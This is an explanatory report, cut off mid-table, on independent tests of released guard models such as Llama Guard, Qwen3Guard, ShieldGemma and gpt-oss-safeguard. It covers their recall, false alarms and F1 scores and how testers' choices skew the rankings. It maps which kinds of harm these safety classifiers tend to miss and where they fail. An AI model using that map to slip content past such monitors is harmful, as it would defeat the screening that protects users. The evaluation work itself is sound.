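# How accurate released guard models are: independent tests of what they catch, what they wrongly block and what they miss

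## What guard models do and how outsiders test them

A guard model is a classifier that screens the inputs and outputs of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. It judges whether a user's request, a model's answer or an AI agent's planned action is safe. Most guards are themselves language models that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) for this task. Several developers, including Meta, Google, OpenAI, IBM and NVIDIA, publish the weights of their guards (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download a guard and run it alongside whatever model a product uses.

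A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can therefore add screening without training a classifier itself. Whether that screening meaningfully improves safety depends on how much harmful content the guards catch in real products and how much harmless content they block. Developers publish figures on both, but they choose the tests. Independent measurements are more informative, although the testers have their own interests and must settle many details before they can give a guard a single score.

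### From message to decision

The product's software first assembles an input for the guard. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the developer documentation for Llama Guard 4, gives a typical template. It opens with a sentence specifying whether to judge the user's message or the AI model's. The policy, which is the written definition of harm, follows as a list of categories coded S1 to S14, including violent crimes (S1), indiscriminate weapons (S9) and self-harm (S11). The conversation comes next, followed by an instruction to assess only the last message. The guard then writes "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if the message is unsafe, lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line. A question about how to make a bomb should produce "unsafe" and "S9".

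Other guards return a number. Shieldstral, a guard from the French company Mistral, takes a yes/no question such as whether a text promotes violence. Its developers explain in *Shieldstral* (2026) that they compare the model's raw scores for the two possible answers, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, and turn them into a single value between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

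Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point for "yes" gives about 0.73. The product treats an item as unsafe when $s$ passes a threshold, which Mistral sets at 0.5 by default. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless messages, and raising it does the reverse. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a coarser version of this control in the guard model from Alibaba's Qwen Team. The model can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the operator decides whether to count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

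The policy can be a fixed list that the guard learned in training or a text that the operator writes, and this choice affects accuracy considerably. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard that uses an operator's written policy. It takes the policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion and its reasoning. Reasoning takes time and computing power, so for some domains in its own products, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over all content and passes only the items relevant to the domain to a slower reasoning model.

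A guard model's verdict has no effect until the product acts on it by blocking the message, letting it through or sending it to a human reviewer. The model card of *HaloGuard1 Gen 0.8B*, a small guard from July 2026, also lists logging and rerouting. The same error therefore has very different consequences in different products. For example, the user never notices a false alarm that is only logged.

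Products can place a guard before the main model, after it, or both. An input guard screens the user's request before the model answers, so the model doesn't have to generate answers to blocked requests. It can also stop a jailbreak, a prompt crafted to get around the model's own safety training. An output guard screens the answer. It can catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, and it spares the user a refusal when the main model has handled a bad request well. Meta makes this last point in its model card for Llama Guard 4 (NVIDIA hosts a copy), and adds that in some internal tests input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but led to more refusals. With output screening, the product may also have to hold back text until the guard has finished. The Qwen Team offers a variant of its guard that classifies an answer piece by piece as the main model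 writes it.

Judging requests and judging answers require different inputs. Meta specifies that Llama Guard's template must leave out the answer when the model judges a request, but must include both the request and the answer when it judges an answer, because the request supplies context. A good score on one task is also weak evidence about the other. On WildGuardTest, a benchmark (a standard set of labelled test items) that covers both tasks, the Qwen Team scored Llama Guard 4 at 73.0 out of 100 for requests and 66.4 for answers.

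### The main released guards

Outside testers keep testing the same few families of guard models. Meta's Llama Guard is one of the most common baselines. An earlier page of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes three versions of Llama Guard 3, two for text and one for text with an image. Llama Guard 4 followed on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025), and Meta's documentation still presents it as the latest version. Google introduced its text guards in *ShieldGemma* (2024), and its family page, also titled *ShieldGemma*, lists only one later addition, a model for images. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, published WildGuard in 2024.

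Other developers have moved faster. IBM designed Granite Guardian to flag harmful content, answers that a source document does not support, and faulty calls to software tools. LLM Reference, a catalogue of models, dates version 4.1 to 29 April 2026. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) merges two of the company's earlier guards, one for images and one for custom policies. Mistral announced its guard on 4 August 2026 in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, lists the guard's languages and compares its results with those of other guards.

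| Family | Developer | Size (billions of parameters) | Date | Declared coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 1, 8, 11 | 2024 | Text in several languages; images with English text (11B only) |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 7 | 2024 | Harmful requests, harmful answers, refusals |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2, 9, 27 | July 2024 | Four main types of harm in text; separate 4B model for images |
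| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 | April 2025 | 14 categories; text and images |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4, 8 | October 2025 | Nine categories; text in 119 languages and dialects |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20, 120 | October 2025 | Text only; any policy the operator writes |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | 8 | April 2026 | Harm, jailbreaks, unsupported answers, faulty tool calls, custom criteria |
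| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 4 | June 2026 | Text and one image; 12 languages; fixed or custom policy |
| Shieldstral 1.0 | Mistral | 3 | August 2026 | Text and images; 12 languages; any policy phrased as a question |

A guard whose developer says it supports 119 languages may not be equally accurate in all of them. Mistral warns that Shieldstral's reliability varies with how well its training data covered a language or subject. Outside tests also lag behind the newest models, because smaller developers kept presenting new guards through the autumn of 2026. A late-2026 study that includes WildGuard, for example, is testing a model more than two years old.

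### Recall, false alarms, precision and F1

Suppose that a tester runs a guard on 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and gets the following (invented) counts.

| | Guard flags | Guard lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful:

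$$\text{Recall} = \frac{80}{100} = 80\% \qquad \text{False-positive rate} = \frac{45}{900} = 5\% \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{80}{125} = 64\%$$

F1, the figure that most studies put first, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards that screen reasoning models, uses the standard definition:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 71\%$$

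F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two, so high recall alone cannot give a guard a high F1 when there are many harmless messages. Instead of the false-positive rate, some testers report specificity, which is 100% minus that rate, or 95% here.

F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, which suits few products. It also depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, because a guard's precision falls as harmful messages become rarer. A guard that flagged every prompt in XSTest, a popular test of false alarms with 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, would reach an F1 of about 62%. Flagging all the invented messages above would give an F1 of about 18%. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the recall and false-positive rate behind it.

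### Who does the testing

Public bodies, such as government safety institutes, have the least to gain from any particular result because they have no guard to sell. Their remit can still skew their tests. An institute with a national security mandate will give weapons and hacking more weight than harassment, so they will affect its average score more. An institute that relies on companies for access to unreleased systems might also hesitate to embarrass them, though this pressure is weaker for released guards, which it can download without asking anyone.

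Most academic researchers have no commercial stake, but journals and conferences reward new datasets and surprising failures. This gives researchers a reason to collect difficult items, so the resulting scores may understate how well guards handle ordinary traffic. Many research groups also build guards. The Allen Institute for AI developed both WildGuard and WildGuardTest, which presumably reflect the same view of what counts as harmful. In the Qwen Team's results for requests, WildGuard ties for first place on WildGuardTest with an F1 of 88.9 but ranks in the middle on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts from a public chatbot demo. One would expect this pattern if a guard had an advantage on its developer's own test, but the pattern does not prove it.

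Some companies that test guards don't sell one but still have a stake in the results. In August 2026 LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, published *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, which tested six guards on 73 tasks from the company's own biosecurity benchmark. Thirty-three of the tasks simulated dangerous requests and 40 were routine research. LatchBio stands to gain from poor results because they draw attention to its benchmark and support its complaint that safety systems obstruct legitimate biology. The company discloses its method and acknowledges that several of the guards were not trained for such material. The small number of tasks is a larger problem than the company's stake in the results. Llama Guard 4 caught 25 of the 33 dangerous requests (76%), and with so few requests the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 59% to 87%.

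Some testers work with a guard's developer. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, produced *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with NVIDIA, which made several of the guards compared. Artificial Analysis states that it carried out the analysis independently. It ran every guard on the same 7,232 prompts and published the exact instructions it used, which is more than many academic papers do. Even so, a partner can influence which datasets and competitors are included, and a tester that hopes for further partnerships has some reason to please its current partner. A developer can also decline to publicise a study that goes badly.

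When a guard model expects a policy from its operator, its test score depends partly on how well the tester writes that policy. The published instructions show that NVIDIA's guards ran on their native format or on templates NVIDIA had documented, while Artificial Analysis had to write policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. It gave ShieldGemma a single broad guideline covering weapons, fraud, hate, privacy and more. Google's team had trained the model on a separate definition for each type of harm, and in its own evaluation took the highest score across those definitions. The test therefore used ShieldGemma in a way its developers had not intended, which may have put it at a disadvantage even if nobody meant to.

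Differences in how testers run guards are hard to avoid. Mozilla.ai, which builds open tools for AI developers, explains in *Introducing any-guardrail* that most guards have their own logic for preparing inputs and interpreting outputs, and that each usually covers only some harms. Any tester must therefore make dozens of small decisions for each guard. Developers who use released guards as baselines for a new guard have the strongest incentive to favor their own in these decisions, and they produce a large share of the available results.

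The Qwen Team's largest guard outscores PolyGuard, the best competitor in its comparison, only when the guard's mode can change from one benchmark to the next. The team took the higher of the strict and loose modes' scores on each of seven English benchmarks of requests, which gave an average F1 of 90.0 against PolyGuard's 87.0. With a fixed mode, the average calculated from the same table is 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose. The team discloses the practice openly and has a reasonable case for it, since benchmarks disagree about borderline content and an operator could choose the mode that suits a product. But the operator would need labelled examples from that product to know which mode to choose, and the competitors' scores involved no such choice.

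Mistral instead averaged Qwen3Guard's two modes when comparing it with Shieldstral. This gives Qwen3Guard a score of 75.6 on ToxicChat, while the Qwen Team reports 82.8 for loose mode. Shieldstral scores 84.1, so it leads by 8.5 points against the average but by 1.3 against loose mode. Neither approach is obviously right, and the average doesn't describe a guard that anyone would actually run.

The choice of threshold can also inflate a guard's reported score. Google's ShieldGemma paper reports the "optimal F1", the F1 at the most favourable threshold, for models that return scores, and the ordinary F1 for models that return only a label. It also takes some competitors' scores from earlier papers instead of running the models again. Google's 9-billion-parameter guard reached an optimal F1 of 69.4 on ToxicChat, but Mistral measured 62.4 for the same guard at a threshold of 0.5. Some of the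 gap may come from differences in the policy text, but an operator using a default threshold should expect a score nearer the lower figure.

Two comparisons from autumn 2026 involve similar choices. In *Exstill* (2026), the developers of a pair of guards called Polyglot tested them against four released guards on 72,229 items in six languages, using the Qwen Team's best-mode rule. Llama Guard 4 cannot benefit from the rule because it has only two labels. However, the rule probably does not explain all of Llama Guard 4's deficit of 13 to 15 points against the larger Polyglot guard in English, since it added less than four points to the Qwen Team's own average. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares fifteen guards, using each guard's published prompt format. When testing answers, however, the testers submitted only the text, as if a user had written it, which removes the context that Meta's instructions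 require. They note that no third party has reproduced the comparison, and report that two versions of their testing software gave precision figures of 0.689 and 0.568 on the same set of 945 answers.

Rivals' numbers can still be useful. Where a guard offers few settings to adjust, rivals tend to agree. The Qwen Team and Mistral both tested Llama Guard 4 on requests from five of the same benchmarks, and their F1 scores differ by at most 1.3 points. On ToxicChat, for instance, they found 51.3 and 51.0. Both companies would welcome a low score for Meta, but two teams are unlikely to distort their results by the same amount.

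Meta objects to such comparisons because guards follow different policies, and it leaves competitors out of its own model card for that reason. Outside benchmarks can also differ from Meta's policy. Llama Guard 4 has no category for profanity, so a benchmark that counts crude language as toxic will record misses that Meta would regard as correct decisions. But differing definitions can't explain every miss. On its own test set and under its own policy, Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 catches 69% of harmful English answers and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones.

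## How much harmful English text guards catch in large benchmarks

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 English items. Llama Guard 4 caught 33% of the harmful ones, about half the 69% recall that Meta reports for it. The researchers work at Domyn, a company with no guard in the comparison, and presented the results at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference.

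### Fourteen guards on 79,331 items

The Domyn team pooled four public datasets. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, both collections of harmful requests, contributed 103 and 154 items. BeaverTails, a set of questions paired with AI answers that people had judged for safety, contributed 11,553. The other 67,521 items, 85% of the total, came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence fragments from the web. By the study's labels, 43,393 items (54.7%) are unsafe.

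The team kept only eight kinds of harm: violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, profanity, threats and health misinformation. It dropped requests about cybercrime, weapons, terrorism and financial crime, so the results don't cover some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

The table lists the guards in the study's order, by recall. The false-positive rates are calculated from the study's recall and precision figures.

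| Guard | Size (billions of parameters) | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4 | 84.0 | 46 | 75.6 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 8 | 77.3 | 31 | 76.1 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 73.8 | 33 | 73.4 |
| MD-Judge | 7 | 70.9 | 31 | 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 | 68.8 | 25 | 72.6 |
| DynaGuard | 4 or 8 (the paper gives both) | 66.6 | 24 | 71.5 |
| DuoGuard | 0.5 | 63.6 | 24 | 69.3 |
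| EthicalEye | 0.27 | 60.3 | 36 | 63.5 |
| PoliteGuard | 0.11 | 58.7 | 54 | 57.8 |
| GuardReasoner | 3 | 51.1 | 22 | 60.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 | 45.5 | 12 | 58.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 33.3 | 11 | 46.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 24.9 | 7 | 38.0 |
| MetaHateBERT | 0.11 | 15.8 | 10 | 25.4 |
| *Flagging everything* | – | 100 | 100 | 70.7 |

Three of the 14 are small classifiers with narrower purposes. EthicalEye detects toxic language, MetaHateBERT detects hate speech, and Intel's PoliteGuard rates politeness. PoliteGuard flags 59% of the harmful items and 54% of the harmless ones, which is barely better than guessing.

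Harsh and colleagues rank guards by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. That priority is defensible, but recall alone can't identify a good guard, because a program that flagged every item would rank first. In their abstract, they report Qwen3Guard's 84% recall but not that the guard also flagged almost half of the harmless items.

The false-positive rate follows from the published figures. Llama Guard 4 caught 33.32% of 43,393 harmful items, or about 14,459. Its precision was 78.51%, so it must have flagged about 18,417 items in all, and the difference is the number of false alarms among the 35,938 harmless items:

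$$\text{False-positive rate} = \frac{18{,}417 - 14{,}459}{35{,}938} \approx 11\%$$

A chart in the same paper conflicts with its tables on false-positive rates. The chart's confusion matrices (grids that count correct and incorrect decisions) imply rates of 27% for Llama Guard 4 and 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard, while the tables imply 11% and 7%. For Qwen3Guard, both imply 46%. The tables are more credible because their accuracy figures also fit the lower rates, whereas the chart implies a precision of 60% for Llama Guard 4. The error matters to anyone choosing a guard because the chart makes the two most permissive large guards appear to block a lot of harmless text as well as miss harmful text.

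Flagging everything is a useful baseline for F1 too. It would have a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the harmful share of the data:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 0.547 \times 1}{0.547 + 1} \approx 0.71$$

Only six of the 14 guards beat this. On the RealToxicityPrompts items alone, five beat the score of about 64% that a guard would get by flagging everything. These results show that F1 is a poor measure when more than half of the items are harmful. They don't make the other guards worthless, since no operator could run a product that blocked everything.

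Subtracting the false-positive rate from recall gives a fairer comparison, because a guard that flags everything or nothing scores zero. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard then leads with 46 points, followed by Granite Guardian with 44. Qwen3Guard drops to seventh with 38. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard stay near the bottom, with 22 and 18, so raising fewer false alarms does not fully explain their low ranks.

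### One label moves Qwen3Guard from first place to tenth

Qwen3Guard's lead depends on how the tester treats its "controversial" label. The Domyn team counted controversial items as unsafe. When it counted them as safe instead, recall fell from 84.0% to 46.8%, which would place the guard tenth. Precision rose from 68.8% to 89.1%, and F1 fell from 75.6% to 61.3%.

By the same calculation, counting controversial items as safe instead of unsafe lowers the false-positive rate from 46% to about 7%. The guard must have called roughly 30,200 items controversial, 38% of the whole benchmark, and nearly half of those were harmless by the study's labels. Recall minus the false-positive rate barely changes, from 38 points to 40, so the switch makes the guard less cautious but about as good as before at telling harmful from harmless text.

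This follows from how Alibaba's developers made the "controversial" label. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, they trained stricter and more lenient versions of a classifier on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, and applied the label to items that the versions classified differently. The label therefore covers borderline cases, which benchmarks also classify differently. In the developers' own tests of the 4-billion-parameter guard, strict mode lowers F1 on ToxicChat from 82.8 to 69.5 but raises it on Aegis, another set of prompts, from 76.3 to 90.8.

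Harsh and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a product must either block an item or allow it. Products have other options, such as human review, but few companies could review 38% of their traffic.

Qwen3Guard in loose mode and gpt-oss-safeguard both wrongly flag about 7% of the harmless items, but Qwen3Guard catches 47% of the harmful ones and gpt-oss-safeguard 25%. Llama Guard 4 catches less than Qwen3Guard's loose mode and raises more false alarms. Being quicker to flag text therefore can't explain Qwen3Guard's lead over either model. Some of the lead may come from Alibaba's definition of unsafe content, which explicitly covers the insults and offensive language common in this benchmark.

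### What the labels measure

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) created *RealToxicityPrompts* to find out whether a language model would continue innocent text in a toxic way, not to test guards. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and cut each into a "prompt" and a "continuation". The prompts average 11.7 tokens (words or parts of words), and very few resemble something a user would ask a chatbot to do.

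The labels for these fragments are based on scores from Perspective API, an automatic comment-moderation service, rather than on human judgement. The service scored each half for toxicity, which it defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion, and for related attributes such as threats and profanity. The Domyn team averaged the two halves' scores for each of seven attributes, took the highest average, and labelled the item unsafe if it exceeded 0.5. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how closely guards agree with an older classifier about offensive language.

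Averaging the two halves' scores is also a problem because toxicity usually sits in only one half of the sentence, as Gehman and colleagues found. If the first half scores 0.1 and the second 0.95, the average is 0.525 and the item counts as unsafe. The Domyn team writes that it tested only prompts. If the guards saw only the first half, some of their recorded misses were harmless fragments.

Perspective's scores for the same text have also changed. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the fragments in February 2023, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Threat scores changed more than those for any other attribute. The Domyn study combines the scores differently, so its count of unsafe items wouldn't necessarily fall by as much. But if its labels use the original scores, as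 seems likely, some of the guards' "misses" would be correct decisions under Perspective's newer scores.

The choice of 0.5 as the cut-off also affects the results. At a cut-off of 0.7, which counts only the fragments that Perspective scored as most toxic as harmful, Llama Guard 4's recall rises from 33% to 50% and gpt-oss-safeguard's from 25% to 33%. Many, but far from all, of the misses are therefore borderline items. The paper's claim that its rankings are stable holds fairly well for recall but doesn't hold for F1. Qwen3Guard has the highest F1 at a cut-off of 0.4 but ranks tenth at 0.7, behind Llama Guard 4. At 0.3 and 0.4, flagging every fragment would give a higher F1 than any of the 14 guards achieves.

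BeaverTails has better labels because people made them, but the study may have used them wrongly. *BeaverTails* (2023) explains that annotators judged each question together with its answer, and a guard that sees only the question can't know that the answer was harmful. This can't explain most of the misses, because Qwen3Guard, MD-Judge and WildGuard all flagged more than 93% of these items, so the questions must usually look suspicious. Llama Guard 4 flagged 63%, close to Meta's own figure of 69%, and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 36%.

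All of the study's harmless items come from RealToxicityPrompts. Harsh and colleagues say this is because the other three datasets contain only harmful content, but annotators judged 43% of the 30,207 pairs in the smaller release of BeaverTails to be safe. Including the safe pairs would have given the study human-labeled harmless items from conversations with an AI. Its false-positive rates are instead based on web fragments that Perspective scored below 0.5, many of them only just below, and may differ greatly from the rates on ordinary chatbot traffic.

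### Recall by type of harm

Averaged over the study's 14 guards, recall is highest for suicide and self-harm and lowest for threats, so threats appear to be the hardest category to detect.

| Recall (%) | Average of 14 | Qwen3Guard | MD-Judge | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard | EthicalEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 78 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 81.5 | 61.3 | 41.6 |
| Violence | 71 | 98.0 | 98.9 | 80.7 | 36.5 | 18.6 |
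| Hate speech | 62 | 89.2 | 80.7 | 32.8 | 34.1 | 48.3 |
| Sexual content | 59 | 89.1 | 66.5 | 29.7 | 26.8 | 77.5 |
| Health misinformation | 57 | 82.2 | 85.6 | 57.4 | 22.0 | 21.5 |
| Harassment | 54 | 77.8 | 57.2 | 18.6 | 22.9 | 89.5 |
| Profanity | 51 | 76.3 | 43.1 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 92.3 |
| Threats | 43 | 72.6 | 67.6 | 20.5 | 11.4 | 44.2 |

Much of this pattern probably reflects where the items came from. BeaverTails supplied all of the self-harm items and was a main source for violence and health. RealToxicityPrompts supplied most of the profanity and threats. EthicalEye's results fit this explanation. It is a toxicity classifier, and it is the best of the 14 at harassment and profanity, where the labels came from another toxicity classifier, but among the worst at violence.

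Llama Guard 4 misses about 19% of violence and self-harm but 83% of what Harsh and colleagues call implicit harms. They suggest that it matches keywords instead of understanding meaning. But their implicit harms include profanity, which is the easiest category to find with a list of keywords. A simpler explanation for the missed profanity is that Meta's policy doesn't cover it.

The sizes of the categories are uncertain too. The counts in the paper's table of unsafe items add up to 78,380, but the benchmark has only 43,393 unsafe items. The self-harm count is plausible because all 173 items come from BeaverTails, but that is a small sample for testing a guard on such a serious matter.

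Guards also performed unevenly across types of harm on another benchmark, *PolyGuard*, which shares its name with one of the guards in Alibaba's comparison. It tested 19 guards in eight domains, including finance and law, and many guards' F1 scores varied widely from one risk category to another.

### Size

The Domyn paper reports a positive correlation between guard size and performance across 14 models (r = 0.21, p = 0.48). The correlation is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that larger guards are not safer, or its description at one point of an inverse correlation. The models also differ in training data, policy and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

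A bigger guard from the same developer is usually a little better, but the choice of developer matters more. In the Qwen Team's tests on English requests, average best-mode F1 rises from 88.1 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 90.0 for the 8-billion one. On the leaderboard of GuardBench, a benchmark from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the 2-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 scores 87.3 on English prompts and the 8-billion version 90.1. Google's two ShieldGemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, score almost the same.

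### GuardBench and its leaderboard

*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) is a common test meant to replace the few datasets that each developer picked for itself. The researchers reviewed more than 100 datasets, selected 35, and added five of their own. Four of the new sets are machine translations of about 31,000 prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. The fifth, UnsafeQA, contains 22,180 answers to harmful questions. A model without safety training wrote the answers, following instructions to answer some questions safely and others unsafely, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

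Their selection rules would have excluded most of the Domyn benchmark. They rejected datasets labelled by automatic tools, such as RealToxicityPrompts. They also left out social network posts, which differ from conversations with an AI, and jailbreaks, which were not their focus. Nineteen of the 40 datasets contain only harmful items, so they can reveal a guard's misses but not its false alarms. The researchers warn against using good results on such datasets to make claims about a guard's quality.

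The original paper tested guards that are now old, but their recall depended strongly on the dataset. Llama Guard 2 caught 96% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, 81% in HarmBench, 55% in HarmfulQA and 44% in DoNotAnswer. On DoNotAnswer, even the best guard, MD-Judge, caught only half.

Mistral 7B, an ordinary chat model with no safety fine-tuning, came close to the specialised guards. It scored an F1 of 80.4 on the pooled English prompts, compared with 82.8 for Llama Guard 2. A better-written policy raised Mistral 7B's score to 85.6.

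The public leaderboard opened in 2025 and ranks 15 guards by their average F1 score across English prompts, English answers and the four translated sets. It doesn't include Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Guard (rank) | English prompts | English answers | Average of all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B (1) | 90.1 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| NVIDIA Aegis Defensive (5) | 85.0 | 78.7 | 82.2 |
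| Llama Guard 3 8B (9) | 82.5 | 77.4 | 78.3 |
| MD-Judge v0.1 (11) | 86.1 | 85.9 | 74.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B (13) | 77.2 | 64.9 | 71.2 |

A guard that flagged every prompt would score well here too. About 61% of the translated prompts are harmful, and if the English originals have the same share, flagging everything would give an F1 of about 76. ShieldGemma 2B, at 77, is barely above that, while Granite Guardian 3.1 is 14 points above it. Only 7% of the prompts in GuardBench's version of ToxicChat are harmful, so flagging everything there would score about 13. Llama Guard 2's 42 on ToxicChat is therefore a far larger improvement over flagging everything than ShieldGemma 2B's 77 on the pooled prompts, even though the score is much lower.

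A week after the GuardBench leaderboard opened, IBM Research reported in *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* that its models held six of the top ten places. It credited the quality of its training data, which included labels from people of diverse backgrounds and synthetic examples from attacks on its own older models. The count is correct, but all six are versions of Granite Guardian, and the leaderboard lists only 15 guards. IBM's lead is also narrower in English than the overall ranking suggests. On English answers, MD-Judge trails the top Granite model by 0.4 points, although MD-Judge had the advantage of training on data from BeaverTails, one of GuardBench's sources.

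IBM's product page *Granite trust, safety and security* repeats the count and, like the article, wrongly presents GuardBench as a measure of how well guards detect hallucinations and jailbreaks. Bassani and Sanchez tested only whether guards could separate safe from unsafe content, and they deliberately excluded jailbreaks.

### Why the rankings differ

The two benchmarks have different winners mainly because they tested different models. The leaderboard doesn't include Qwen3Guard, which came first in the Domyn study, or Granite Guardian 3.3, which the Domyn team also tested. ShieldGemma 2B is the only guard tested in the same version in both benchmarks, and it does poorly in both.

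Results for one version of a guard model may not hold for the next. In the Qwen Team's tests on English requests, Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9, below Llama Guard 3's 79.4. A model page at Ollama (2026), a distributor of open models, lists a safety F1 of 0.79 for Granite Guardian 4.1, slightly below the 0.81 of version 3.3.

The choice of measure explains more of the difference. When the Domyn results are ranked by F1, as in GuardBench, Granite Guardian moves ahead of MD-Judge, which matches the order on GuardBench's English prompts. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma rank below those two models in both tests. The main disagreement is that Llama Guard beats ShieldGemma on GuardBench but loses to it in the Domyn study, which used mostly offensive web text and tested a newer version of Llama Guard.

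The tester's setup matters most for gpt-oss-safeguard, which has no default policy. The Domyn team wrote policies for its own categories, while *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guards for Taiwan, used Llama Guard's policies. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a report from a rival developer, gpt-oss-safeguard averages an F1 of 80.9 on six English benchmarks of AI answers, more than twice its 38.0 in the Domyn study. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large to treat 25% as the model's general recall.

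HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which contain direct requests for harmful help, are the smallest part of the Domyn study but may be the most relevant to a chatbot operator. Recall is much higher on them than on the rest of the study.

| Recall (%) | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 80.1 | 94.8 | 100 | 54.5 |
| WildGuard | 66.6 | 93.1 | 100 | 100 |
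| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 99.0 | 100 |
| ShieldGemma | 37.9 | 65.3 | 81.6 | 89.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 22.0 | 63.1 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20.2 | 36.3 | 80.6 | 83.1 |

Llama Guard 4 caught about 93% of these 257 requests and gpt-oss-safeguard about 82% (95% confidence interval roughly 77% to 86%). Qwen3Guard's 54.5% on StrongREJECT is hard to reconcile with its perfect score on HarmBench. The paper attributes the low score to "dataset-specific biases", but an error in the test is also possible. The high scores are better evidence that guards stop blunt, familiar requests than that they would stop a determined user, because plainly worded requests are the easiest to recognise and these have been public since 2024, so developers may have trained on them.

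## How the written policy changes what a guard flags

gpt-oss-safeguard's recall of 24.9% in the Domyn study depended on the policies that the testers wrote as well as on the model. Any test score belongs to a guard and a policy together, and the remedy for a low score depends on which of them caused it.

### Fixed and user-written policies

A guard with a fixed policy learns that policy from labelled training examples. An operator who disagrees with the definition of "unsafe" in Qwen3Guard or WildGuard therefore has to retrain the guard or choose another one.

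Guards for user-written policies, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and DynaGuard, learn to apply whatever rules they receive, so the operator can change the policy by editing its text. Llama Guard falls in between, because Meta trained it on the list of categories in its template.

A writing tool for novelists should allow the request "Write a steamy romance scene between two consenting adults," and a homework app for children should block it. Both policies are reasonable, so the request has no correct label until someone chooses between them. If a benchmark's labels follow the homework app's policy and the guard is given the writing tool's policy, allowing the request counts as a miss even though the guard applied its policy correctly.

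Such disagreements can produce very low scores. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on DynaBench, a set of 543 examples with user-written rules, such as bans on emojis and requirements to thank the customer. Even with the rules added to its input, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard flagged only 6 of the 267 violations (2%), while DynaGuard's 8-billion version caught 69%. This shows that adding new rules to the input of a fixed-policy guard barely changes what it flags. It isn't evidence that Qwen3Guard is bad at finding harm, because breaking a rule like the emoji ban isn't a safety problem.

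More training can change how a guard applies a written policy. Feng and colleagues made their own guard, AdaGuard, by training Qwen3Guard further on thousands of examples with varying policies. The 8-billion-parameter version caught 75% of the DynaBench violations, but based on the published figures, it also wrongly flagged about 21% of the compliant examples.

### Four configurations in one comparison

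In its comparison with NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis ran the models in four configurations.

| Configuration | Models | Who wrote the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Native format | Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 Content Safety, OpenAI's hosted moderation service | The developer |
| Prompt template from the developer's documentation | Nemotron Safety Guard v3, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, WildGuard | The developer |
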